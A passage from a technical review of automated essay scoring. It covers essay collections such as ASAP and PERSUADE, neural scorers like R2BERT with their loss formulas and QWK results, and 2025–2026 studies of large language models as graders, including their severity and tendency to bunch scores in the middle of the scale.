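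ASAP 2.0 was the basis of a second Kaggle competition, in 2024. It has about 25,000 source-based argumentative essays by US secondary students, with demographic data and a common scale from 1 to 6. Despite its name, it is closer to PERSUADE than to the original ASAP. It shares prompts and many essays with PERSUADE, so training a program on one and testing it on the other is not an independent check.

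| Collection | Essays | Prompts | Writers | Score scale | QWK between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP and ASAP++ | 12,978 | 8 | US students, grades 7–10 | Differs by prompt | 0.61–0.85 (2012 test essays) |
| TOEFL11 | 12,100 | 8 | TOEFL takers with 11 first languages | Low, medium, high | — |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | Over 25,000 | 15 | US students, grades 6–12 | 1–6 | 0.745 |
| ELLIPSE | About 6,500 | 44 | English learners, grades 8–12 | 1–5, in half points | — |
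| ASAP 2.0 | About 25,000 | 7 | US secondary students | 1–6 | — |

### Why results on ASAP may not carry over

Li and Ng give several reasons for concern that the field may have overfitted ASAP, meaning that years of work on one collection may have produced programs that suit its peculiarities and would do worse on other collections.

The writers' language background may affect how hard a collection is to score. Much of the demand for automated scoring comes from standardized tests such as the TOEFL and SAT, and many test takers are still learning English. Learners make more grammatical errors than native speakers, and their common errors differ with their first language. If ASAP's writers are mostly native speakers, its essays may be easier to score because grammar matters less in them.

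Nobody knows the first languages of ASAP's writers. Li and Ng expect most of them to be native English speakers, while Bashendy and colleagues list them as second-language learners. Li and Ng are more likely to be right, since the essays come from ordinary state tests in US schools.

The time limit is also a concern because fluent writers write more in a timed test, so longer essays tend to earn higher scores. A program can then appear to judge quality when it is largely measuring length. Li and Ng contrast this with homework that must be 500 to 600 words long. Nearly all such essays would be about the same length, so a program that had learned to reward length would lose one of its best predictors of the score.

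Researchers also know little about the essays in ASAP. Li and Ng ask, for instance, what share of its persuasive essays are actually persuasive. If nearly all are, a program could score them accurately without learning to tell a convincing argument from a weak one, and it would then fail on a collection where that difference determines the score.

Researchers commonly report one QWK averaged over all eight prompts, but Perelman's account of the prompts also suggests that half of this average has little to do with writing. Four of the eight ask for short answers, which raters scored for reading comprehension. A program could raise its average by getting better at recognizing correct facts in these answers, such as facts about airships, without getting better at scoring essays.

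Li and Ng argue that accuracy on ASAP alone can't support general claims. They recommend testing every program on at least one more public collection, preferably of essays written by language learners or without a time limit. They report no experiment of their own, and none of this proves that programs trained on ASAP fail elsewhere.

The choice of the second collection determines what the test can show. TOEFL11 would test a program on learners' English, but it would show little about the effect of a time limit because its writers also had one. PERSUADE is a limited test of how a program scores learners' English, because between 77% and 98% of the writers on each of Zhang and colleagues' seven prompts were proficient in English. For essays written without a time limit, Li and Ng suggest ICLE++, a scored set of essays by learners of English.

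### Why researchers kept using it

More than ten years after its release, ASAP was still the main collection for evaluating scoring programs, which Li and Ng consider unusual for such a popular research topic. They think the main reason is that essays are hard to get. Researchers can collect news articles or social media posts by the million, but several instructors may need many years to build a sizeable set of classroom essays. Trained experts must then score the essays, and crowdsourcing (paying many people online to do small tasks) is not a reliable substitute.

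To build LAILA, a collection of Arabic essays, Bashendy and colleagues made 27 visits to 24 high schools in Qatar over an academic year. They needed consent from students and parents, an IT teacher and proctors at each session, and a paid team of six annotators and three supervisors. LAILA contains 7,859 essays, about three-fifths as many as ASAP.

Testing companies hold huge numbers of scored essays but seldom publish them. Li and Ng urge the companies to release essays, as was done with TOEFL11, or, if they can't, to release language models trained on them. According to Bashendy and colleagues, TOEFL11 is not free to download, but ASAP is. ASAP also has up to 1,800 essays on a single prompt, enough to train a separate program for each prompt, as most researchers did.

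Habit is also part of the reason researchers kept using ASAP. Li and Ng describe a standard way to publish in the field, which is to propose a sophisticated neural model and show that it beats competing models on a collection such as ASAP. Researchers who switch to another collection can no longer compare their model with the many earlier results, and may have to rerun other people's programs to get new ones. Lack of data has been a weaker reason to stay with ASAP since 2023, when PERSUADE and ELLIPSE became available for free, but neither had a decade of published scores for comparison.

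## Neural networks trained on scored essays

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers designed many neural networks for ASAP, usually training a separate copy on each prompt. The networks grew from about a million weights to more than a hundred million, while average QWK rose from roughly 0.76 to 0.79. These designs are now outdated, but later systems still use many of their parts.

### One letter through the 2016 network

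Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng published one of the first such networks in 2016. The letter about computers that earned a 3 can illustrate its steps.

The network first replaces each word with a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. *Attention-based Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network for Automatic Essay Scoring* (Dong, Zhang and Yang, 2017) reports that Taghipour and Ng kept only the 4,000 most frequent words in the training essays and gave all other words a single "unknown" vector. A misspelling such as "benifet" probably gets this vector, but so would a rare word used well.

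The next step is a convolution, which processes a few neighboring words at a time. A five-word window can cover "so as you can see", a phrase that appears three times in the letter. The convolution multiplies the five word vectors by a set of weights to produce a new vector for the phrase. It uses the same weights at every position, so the phrase gets the same vector each time.

The phrase vectors then go, in order, into an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information along the text. At each position t it updates a memory, c, and produces an output, h:

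c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × new information

h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current vector and its own previous output. The old memory stays when f is near 1, and new information has little effect when i is near 0. The function tanh keeps values between −1 and 1. Because of the memory, the output at the third "so as you can see" can differ from the output at the first.

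The network averages all the outputs into one vector, M, which represents the whole letter. The score is

y = σ(w·M + b)

where w and b are weights and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Final scores on this prompt run from 2 to 12. If both raters gave the letter a 3, its final score is 6, which becomes 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the network's output is 0.47. Converting back gives 2 + 10 × 0.47 = 6.7, which rounds to 7, one point too high.

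Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error over N essays:

L = (1 ÷ N) Σ (y − y*)²

where y* is the rescaled human score. The letter contributes 0.07², or 0.0049, to the sum.

The averaging step greatly improved accuracy. Uto, Xie and Ueno (2020), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Handcrafted Features*, compared an LSTM that averaged its outputs with one that used only the last. Average QWK on ASAP was 0.690 with averaging and 0.550 without. On prompt 8, where a typical story has about 650 words, it was 0.562 with averaging and 0.174 without, evidently because the last output retains little of the earlier text in a long story.

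### Sentences first, then the essay

Dong, Zhang and Yang's network first uses a convolution to turn each sentence of an essay into a vector, and an LSTM then processes the sentence vectors in order. For the letter about computers, the LSTM takes about a dozen steps instead of more than two hundred.

They also replaced plain averaging with attention, a weighted average whose weights the network learns to set. For the outputs h(t) of the LSTM, the calculation is

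a(t) = tanh(W·h(t) + b)

α(t) = exp(v·a(t)) ÷ Σ exp(v·a(s))

M = Σ α(t)·h(t)

where W, b and v are learned and the sum in the second line runs over all the sentences. The weights α add up to 1, so a sentence with a large weight has more influence on the score. The network uses the same method within each sentence to weight its phrases.

The two-stage network with attention reached an average QWK of 0.764, compared with 0.742 for an LSTM that processed the essay word by word and averaged its outputs. Most of the gain came from using two stages, since the two-stage network reached 0.759 with plain averaging. Replacing averaging with attention added only 0.005, and in the word-by-word network it lowered QWK to 0.731.

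The two-stage network's whole improvement in average QWK over the word-by-word LSTM came from prompt 8, which has long essays. QWK on that prompt rose from 0.527 to 0.705. On prompts 1 to 7, the two-stage network averaged 0.772 and the LSTM 0.773.

Dong and colleagues also print the attention weights for one five-sentence answer to prompt 4 and consider them proof that the network finds the key sentences. The weights range from 0.18 to 0.21. Five equal weights would each be 0.20, so a plain average would have given almost the same result for this answer.

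### R2BERT and its two losses

These networks learned about writing mostly from a thousand or so scored essays, whereas BERT had already been trained on more than three billion words of ordinary text. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring Performance via Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on ASAP and named the result R2BERT, after regression and ranking.

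BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that relies on self-attention. In self-attention, each word's new vector is a weighted average of the vectors for all the words in the text, with the largest weights on the most relevant words. Words at the end of an essay can therefore directly affect the vectors for words at the start, without information passing through hundreds of steps as it would in an LSTM. R2BERT puts a marker before the first word, uses BERT's output for that marker to represent the essay, and applies a sigmoid to get the score, much as the 2016 network did.

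What Yang and colleagues changed was the loss. Squared error alone can leave essays in the wrong order. If two essays have human scores of 0.50 and 0.60 and the network gives them 0.56 and 0.54, both errors are small but the weaker essay is ahead. So they added a ranking loss, which they calculate on batches of 16 essays. It converts each score s into the probability that the essay would come first in its batch:

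P(j) = Φ(s(j)) ÷ Σ Φ(s(k))

where Φ is an increasing function with positive values, such as the exponential. The loss is smallest when the probabilities from the network's scores, P′, match those from the human scores, P:

L(ranking) = −Σ P(j) log P′(j)

Ranking alone isn't enough either. Take three essays with human scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and suppose that the network gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If Φ is the exponential, both sets of scores produce the same probabilities (about 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40), so the ranking loss is as low as it can be. But on a scale from 2 to 12, every essay's score is a full point too high. R2BERT therefore combines the two losses:

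L = τ × L(regression) + (1 − τ) × L(ranking)

τ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(γ(E÷2 − e)))

Here L(regression) is the mean squared error, e is the current epoch (one pass through the training essays), E is the total number of epochs (30), and γ is almost exactly 1. With these values, τ is about 0.007 at epoch 10, 0.5 at epoch 15 and 0.993 at epoch 20. In practice, R2BERT learns to rank essays during the first third of training and to match their exact scores during the last third.

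R2BERT, which combines regression and ranking, had an average QWK of 0.794, compared with 0.768 for regression alone and 0.756 for ranking alone. It has 110 million weights, while a simple LSTM has 1.4 million, and it took about 0.9 seconds to score an essay, compared with about 0.001 seconds for the LSTM.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too few for many of the stories on prompt 8. Yang and colleagues used only the first 512 tokens, which gave a QWK of 0.743, and then only the last 512, which gave 0.745. Both scores were higher than any earlier network had achieved with the whole story. Predicting a rater's score apparently doesn't require both the beginning and the end of a story, although the rater presumably read all of it.

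### More text scales and more features

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Use of BERT for Automated Essay Scoring*, scored each essay from several representations and added up the scores. One representation is BERT's output for the opening marker, as in R2BERT. Another takes the largest value in each position across the output vectors of all the tokens. For the others, the program cuts the essay into segments of a fixed length, runs BERT on each segment, and combines the results with an LSTM and attention, repeating this for several segment lengths.

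The opening marker alone gave a QWK of 0.760. Adding the token view raised it to 0.768, and adding the segments raised it to 0.782. Segments also let the program cover a whole long essay, which might have explained the gain. To check, Wang and colleagues tried Longformer, a transformer that accepts much longer texts. It reached 0.746 with only its opening marker and 0.771 with the other views added, so greater length didn't help by itself.

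They then made three more changes, with smaller effects. Training on the other seven prompts before fine-tuning on the target prompt brought QWK to 0.788. Adding two losses brought it to 0.790. One penalizes the model for ranking pairs of essays in the wrong order, and the other uses cosine similarity to compare the model's scores across a batch with the human scores. A technique for reducing overfitting added the last 0.001.

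Uto, Xie and Ueno went back to hand-made features. They measured 25 things about each essay, including its numbers of words, commas and spelling errors and several readability formulas. They attached these numbers to the essay's representation just before the final step, so the score became

y = σ(w·[M, F] + b)

where F is the list of features. This adds only 25 weights to the network. With BERT, average QWK rose from 0.711 to 0.801, and with the output-averaging LSTM it rose from 0.690 to 0.745. A simple statistical model with the features alone reached 0.702, almost as high as BERT without them.

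The gain for BERT was probably smaller than it looks. Uto's plain BERT had QWKs of only 0.391 on prompt 2 and 0.584 on prompt 6, whereas Yang's regression-only version had 0.679 and 0.797. Much of the improvement came from higher scores on these two prompts. On prompt 4, where plain BERT already had 0.886, the features added 0.002.

### Results on ASAP

The first column of scores in this table gives the agreement between two human raters on the 2012 competition's test essays. For prompt 2, it uses the writing score. The other columns give the published QWK between each network's scores and the final score.

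| Prompt | Two human raters | Taghipour and Ng, 2016 (20 networks averaged) | Sentences with attention, 2017 | R2BERT, 2020 | BERT with 25 features, 2020 | Several text scales, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.834 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.688 | 0.682 | 0.719 | 0.651 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.804 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.805 | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.888 | 0.812 |
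| 5 | 0.74 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.813 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.839 | 0.864 | 0.839 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.644 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.645 | 0.766 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.791 |

All five networks have higher average agreement than the raters, but as in the 2012 comparison, the final score on most prompts is easier to match than a single rater's score. Only prompt 2 allows a like-for-like comparison, and there the second rater's agreement was 0.80, while no network's was above 0.72.

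The networks were not clearly better than the commercial programs of 2012 either. Taking the highest QWK among those nine programs on each prompt gives an average of 0.79, about the same as R2BERT. This comparison favors the old programs because no single one was best on every prompt, and the test essays were also different. Still, it suggests that the published networks mostly caught up with what vendors could already do.

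The best trained models of 2025 and 2026 have not improved much on these results. *Rank-Then-Score* (2025) fine-tunes large language models, first to compare pairs of essays and then to use those comparisons to set a score. On ASAP it was comparable to R2BERT, then five years old, and slightly behind NPCR, a 2022 network. NPCR also combines regression with ranking, and its training pushes the representations of similar essays together and those of dissimilar essays apart.

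In *Beyond Holistic Scores*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) merged the six levels of each trait on the computers prompt into weak, fair and strong. An ordinary classifier treats these as three unrelated labels, so it counts mistaking a weak essay for a strong one as no worse than mistaking it for a fair one. Their network instead estimates two probabilities, that the essay is better than weak and that it is better than fair. For a fair essay, the first should be high and the second low. The network agreed with raters better than ordinary classification, regression or the large language models they tested with written instructions. Its QWK can't be compared with the averages in the table because it covers only three levels on one prompt.

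### Splits, seeds and reruns

Researchers usually test on ASAP by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the essays on a prompt into five parts and train five times, each time on three parts, with one part for choosing settings and one for testing. Dong's network and R2BERT were trained and tested on the same division that Taghipour and Ng used. Uto, Xie and Ueno had slightly fewer essays on three of the prompts, so their division can't have been identical. Li and Ng caution that results from different divisions of ASAP are not directly comparable.

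The networks also start from random weights, set by a number called the seed, so two runs on the same essays with different seeds give different scores. Taghipour and Ng reduced this variation by averaging ten convolutional networks and ten LSTMs, which gave 0.761, compared with 0.742 for a single LSTM. The gain from averaging was nearly as large as the gain from Dong's redesign.

Results for similar designs vary a great deal from paper to paper:

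| Average QWK reported by | LSTM, last output | LSTM, averaged outputs | BERT, squared error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | — | 0.742 | — |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.275 | 0.602 | 0.768 |
| Uto and colleagues | 0.550 | 0.690 | 0.711 |
| Wang and colleagues | — | — | 0.760 |

The LSTM designs differ somewhat. Yang's, for instance, had two layers and Uto's had one. Even so, the gap of 0.14 between the highest and lowest LSTM averages is far larger than the 0.03 between Dong's network and R2BERT. How carefully a team sets up and trains a network can matter more than which network it chooses. Wang and colleagues could not reach R2BERT's published figure when they reran it.

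Most papers copy competing systems' published scores instead of rerunning the systems, and sometimes they copy the scores wrongly. For example, EASE, a program with hand-made features, came third in the 2012 contest, and Yang's and Wang's tables list its scores for prompts 2 and 3 in opposite order.

The choice of test essays also adds random error. If QWK behaves roughly like a correlation, its standard error is about (1 − QWK²) ÷ √n, where n is the number of essays. For R2BERT on prompt 8, with 723 essays, the standard error is about 0.017, which gives a margin of error of around ±0.03. The margin for the average over all eight prompts is about ±0.007. Two networks tested on the same essays share some of this error, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise, but the calculation leaves out the effect of the random seed. A difference such as 0.791 against 0.794 is no evidence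 that one network is better.

Running all the designs under one procedure gives a fairer comparison. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, which tested nine methods, including Dong's network and R2BERT, on more than 20,000 PERSUADE essays. However, they kept the settings from the original papers, so a design whose settings suited ASAP may have been at a disadvantage on longer essays.

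### Why the gains became small

Errors in the human scores explain only part of the plateau. On prompt 1, the two raters' QWK was 0.73. If their errors are independent, a perfect program would reach a QWK of about 0.92 against the sum of their scores, while the best network in the table reached 0.852. On prompt 2, a perfect program would reach about 0.89, compared with the networks' 0.72.

A shortage of essays is probably more important. Training on three-fifths of the essays for a prompt typically means about 1,000 essays, and only about 430 for prompt 8. That is very few for adjusting 110 million weights, and several teams did better by adjusting or using fewer weights. Wang and colleagues froze every layer of BERT except the last. A 2019 scorer used only the first three of BERT's twelve layers, which worked best of the configurations tested.

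Earlier methods had also done most of the easy part of the task before neural networks arrived. EASE averaged about 0.70. In 2018 a program that compared short strings of characters and grouped similar words reached 0.785, higher than any neural network published by then. A new network could improve only on what such measurements missed. Much of that probably depends on the quality of ideas and arguments, which a network can't learn very well from a thousand scored essays.

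Training directly for a higher QWK didn't help either. A 2018 network that was trained with QWK as its reward averaged 0.724, below the ordinary LSTM that Dong and colleagues used for comparison.

### Scoring several traits at once

The simplest way to get trait scores is to train a separate network for each trait, but then each one has to learn about words and sentences from scratch. Multi-trait networks share some of that learning. Their loss is usually a sum of the errors on the separate traits:

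L = L(content) + L(organization) + L(word choice) + …

The shared layers learn from all the trait scores for an essay because every term in the loss affects them. If raters didn't score a trait, such as organization on the source-dependent prompts, its term can be left out.

Li and Ng describe three ways of arranging the layers:

- Hussein and colleagues (2020) kept a single network and gave it a separate output layer for each trait. Everything before the last step is shared.
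- Mathias and Bhattacharyya (2020) made a copy of a holistic scorer for each trait and connected the copies through a shared representation layer. Each copy has more layers of its own, so it can specialize more.
- Kumar and colleagues (2022) also used copies, built from Dong's network, but fed the predicted trait scores into the calculation of the holistic score. A low score for organization can then directly lower the overall score.

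Sharing a representation across traits risks making the trait scores nearly the same. Good writers tend to do well on every trait, so the representation may mostly capture overall quality, and average agreement could still look good. Essays 108 and 109 from the Hugging Face dataset are a useful test case, because the first is a point better on content and the second is a point better on every other trait. A network that gave both essays the same score on every trait would never be more than one point off, but it would miss the differences between traits, which are all that trait scores add to an overall score.

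Separate layers for each trait also make a network harder to interpret. Masaki Uto's later trait-scoring model addresses this by replacing them with multidimensional item response theory, a standard statistical method in testing. A few underlying abilities then account for the scores on all the traits, and researchers can examine how strongly each trait depends on each ability.

Favero and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each trait. They object to the common practice of averaging a trait's results over several prompts, because ASAP++ defines its traits separately for different kinds of writing. "Content" in a persuasive letter is different from "content" in an answer about a passage, so an average QWK for content describes neither. They therefore used only the 1,783 letters about computers, which makes their trait scores easier to interpret but doesn't show how well the method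 would work on stories.

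## Large language models as graders

A large language model can score essays without the thousand or so scored examples per prompt that the networks described so far need. In zero-shot scoring, a teacher or researcher gives the model a rubric and an essay and asks for a score. This eliminates nearly all the preparation, but in most tests the scores agree with human raters' scores less closely than a trained network's do.

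### Zero-shot scores from 2026 models

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) ran 22 models on essays from ASAP 2.0. The 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored 1,000 essays. The other four, Claude models from Anthropic, scored only the first 50. The table shows a selection.

| Model | QWK on 1,000 essays | QWK on the first 50 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
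| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 0.748 (0.59–0.85) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0.734 (0.61–0.81) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | 0.613 (0.41–0.75) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.604 | 0.594 (0.38–0.75) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.578 | 0.578 (0.37–0.71) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.502 | 0.610 (0.42–0.76) |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.499 | 0.378 (0.13–0.55) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.268 | 0.298 (0.08–0.49) |

The open-weight models perform worse than trained scorers. None reached 0.70, and their median was 0.481. On the same collection, fine-tuned models from Ormerod and Kehat (2025) reached 0.78 to 0.80, and two human raters agreed at 0.745.

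Claude Fable 5.1 may have closed the gap with the fine-tuned models, but 50 essays are too few to tell. Its interval includes both their results and the best open-weight model's. Scores on the first 50 essays can be misleading, as MiniMax-M2.7's QWK fell from 0.610 on those essays to 0.502 on all 1,000.

Bigger or newer models are not reliably better graders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, did no better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion. Gemma-4-31B was statistically tied with GLM-5.2, which is 24 times its size. The newer GLM-5.3 did worse than GLM-5.2.

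University coursework has produced weaker results. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 to score 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, which mark out of 100. GPT-5.4's QWK with the human marks was 0.609 at Cambridge but only 0.282 at Manchester Metropolitan. Each assignment had one human mark, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent marking. Earlier studies of comparable UK marking found correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93.

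Results vary even more among older studies. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies dated from January 2022 to August 2025 and found QWKs from 0.00 to 0.97. Some of the studies reported only their best result, so the high end of that range probably overstates how well the models agree with human raters.

### What the model receives and returns

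The request that Rangel and Davalos sent for each essay had these parts:

- **Role:** an expert essay rater who uses only the rubric provided
- **Rubric:** the official ASAP 2.0 descriptions of the six scores
- **Essay:** the student's text
- **Task:** one whole-number score from 1 to 6
- **Format:** JSON, a simple data format, with the score and a one-sentence rationale

With the letter about computers and its own rubric in the request, a reply in this format might look like this (the wording is invented):

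`{"score": 3, "rationale": "The letter takes a position but gives it little specific support."}`

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token at each step. The score is the number with the highest probability given everything in the request. In this format the score comes before the rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced it, although some models also generate reasoning before they start the reply.

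The request left out the assignment and the source texts, so the models could not check whether a student had used the evidence accurately. This may explain some of their disagreement with the raters.

Scoring this way is cheap. At list prices, 1,000 essays would cost about $0.29 with Gemma-4-31B and $7.20 with Kimi-K2.6, which generates far more reasoning. Kimi-K2.6 also had a lower QWK, at 0.493.

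### Adding a few scored examples

In few-shot scoring, the request also includes some essays with their human scores. These examples show the model how raters apply the scale, without changing its weights.

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested large language models as graders on 541 essays by third- and fourth-graders, who had read short texts about national parks or crabs. The basic instructions contained the task, the rubric and a request to reason step by step. The fullest version also told the model to act as a rater who knew how children in those grades write, and included five scored essays. Each essay's total score was the sum of its six trait scores and could range from 6 to 30.

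| Scorer | QWK, basic instructions | QWK, fullest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.60 |

PEG, the modern descendant of Page's 1960s program, reached 0.76. It uses more than 800 hand-made features along with neural networks, and its developers trained it on a large number of past essays from the same grades and similar tasks. GPT-4o, given the fullest instructions and only five examples, therefore came most of the way to matching PEG. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, which owns PEG, and the company's raters produced the human scores, so PEG may have had an advantage in matching them. A second human rater reached 0.91, far higher than any program, though on only 57 essays.

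*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) tried several ways of choosing graded essays to show the model as examples, such as picking those most similar to the new essay, or showing one of the best, an average one and one of the worst. Asking the model to reason step by step as well brought no major improvement in preliminary tests.

### Scoring trait by trait

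Trait scores can expose errors that a holistic score hides. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had Llama 3.1 70B score the English learners' essays in ELLIPSE on six traits, each from 1 to 5. Given only the trait names, the model's scores were on average 0.12 points too low for cohesion, but more than a point too low for grammar and for conventions. The instructions didn't mention that the writers were learners, so the model may have been comparing them with native speakers.

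When a model scores all of an essay's traits in a single reply, the scores tend to resemble each other too closely, because one overall impression affects all of them. Measurement specialists call this the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), six inexpensive models scored five traits of Brazilian essays, both in a single reply and with a separate request for each trait. Separate requests lowered the typical correlation among a model's trait scores, beyond what the essays' overall quality explained, from 0.31 to 0.16, but they required five requests per essay instead of one.

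### Comparing pairs of essays

Deciding which of two essays is better may be easier than deciding whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, built a scorer on this idea. It shows a language model the rubric and two essays and asks which is better. Models sometimes favor whichever essay comes first, so it asks again with the order reversed and records a tie if the answers conflict. A small neural network then learns a quality value, s, for each essay from 5,000 such comparisons. It estimates the probability that essay i beats essay j as

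P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Two essays with equal values each have a probability of 0.5, and an advantage of 1 raises it to about 0.73. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the language model's choices. The last step converts the values to the rubric's scale:

score = lowest score + (s − smallest s) ÷ (largest s − smallest s) × (highest score − lowest score)

Shibata and Miyamura compared this with asking for a score directly and with a trait-based method from 2024, in which a language model writes a rubric for each trait, scores each trait separately and combines the scores.

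| Model and collection | Direct score | Trait by trait | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ASAP | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAP | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TOEFL11 | 0.122 | 0.533 | 0.658 |
| Mistral-7B, TOEFL11 | 0.133 | 0.594 | 0.536 |

Pairs worked best except for Mistral-7B on TOEFL11. That model gave inconsistent answers about half the time when the order of the essays changed.

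Part of the improvement probably comes from the conversion, which always gives the best essay in the batch the highest possible score and the worst the lowest. This spreads scores over the whole scale, but it would be unfair in a class where everyone wrote well, because someone would still get a 1. A student's score also depends on who else is in the batch. Even with the improvement, the averages on ASAP are well below the 0.79 or so that trained networks reach.

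Comparisons can also be a step in training. *Pair2Score* (2026), like *Rank-Then-Score*, trains a model to compare essays before it learns to give scores.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Early results for zero-shot scoring were low. In 2023, Mizumoto and Eguchi used GPT-3 to score all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays and got a QWK of 0.388. Combining its scores with measurements of the essays' language raised the QWK to 0.605 according to Gayed, or 0.62 according to Corsi and colleagues. When GPT-3 scored the same essays again, the agreement between its two sets of scores was only 0.682.

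Fine-tuning produced much higher figures. Wang and Gayed (2026) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on TOEFL essays and reached 0.78, well above GPT-4 without fine-tuning. In an earlier 2026 paper, Gayed fine-tuned Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B on just 120 essays. It reached 0.828 on 360 other essays and was within half a point of the human score on 90.56% of them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse with the same training settings.

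Gayed didn't adjust all 27 billion of Gemma's weights. He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition, called an adapter. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that LoRA modifies, the model uses

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. Gayed set r to 64, so B would have 64 columns and A would have 64 rows, which makes 640,000 numbers in all. Training changes only these. The constant α, which he set to 128, controls how strongly the addition affects the model. The adapter is a separate file, so a school could keep one copy of the model and add a different adapter for each test.

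Each training example contained the TOEFL rubric, the topic, the essay and the human score, which was a number such as 3.5 with no explanation.

The rise from 0.388 to 0.828 overstates the progress. GPT-3's 0.388 is for three score bands on eight prompts, while Gemma's 0.828 is for half-point scores on the two prompts it was trained on. The 0.702 from Gayed's July 2026 study is a fairer comparison with GPT-3's result, because the study used the same essays and score bands and tested the model on prompts that were new to it.

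### Harsh and lenient models

Language models differ far more in severity than trained raters do. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. All 12 models correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a grader by correlation alone would miss these differences in severity.

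Eleven of the models also scored essays from ASAP, and all of them gave lower scores on average than the human raters did. On the computers prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores averaged 42% of the score range below the raters', or about two points on the scale from 1 to 6. The two human raters' averages differed by less than 1% of the range.

In Rangel and Davalos's test, 12 of the 18 open-weight models graded more harshly than the raters and six graded more leniently, and the average error was never more than half a point. Severity seems to depend on the rubric and the essays as well as the model.

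Scoring error matters most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM scale, Amazon's Nova Lite would wrongly fail 56% of all students, judging by the human scores. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average error from 100 human-scored essays and corrected for it, which left the errors on individual essays. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of students, but 16% now passed when they should have failed.

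### Scores bunched in the middle

Many models also rarely give scores at the ends of the scale. In Rangel and Davalos's test, 97% of the open-weight models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the raters' scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that raters scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that raters scored 1.

Rater error explains only part of this pattern. Some essays get a 6 because the rater was generous, and even a perfect scorer would give those a lower score. But if the human scores have a reliability of 0.745, error-free scores would still have about 0.86 times the spread of the human scores (the square root of 0.745). The typical model's scores had only 0.62 times the spread.

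Sunkavalli checked for the same bunching of scores on ASAP by grouping essays by one rater's score and comparing the models with the other rater. The models' scores still bunched on prompts 1 and 7, but not on prompt 2. On the long stories of prompt 8, their scores were more widely spread than the raters' scores.

The models severely narrowed the range of marks in the UK coursework. A ten-mark difference between two assignments shrank to about three in the models' marks. First-class work, which starts at 70, lost almost 12 marks on average, and work below 50 gained almost 12.

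Corsi and colleagues tried three remedies, with little success. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks did not improve any of the models. Averaging the three models' marks didn't help much because the models made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised Claude's QWK from 0.459 to 0.491, but increased its average error from 6.7 marks to 7.6, since stretching also enlarges the errors on individual assignments.

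Rangel and Davalos had more success by adding other information. They averaged the scores of the three best open-weight models, combined the average with essay length, and used 100 human-scored essays to set the boundaries between scores. One version of their formula was

s = 0.57 × average score + 1.39 × ln(number of words) − 6.91

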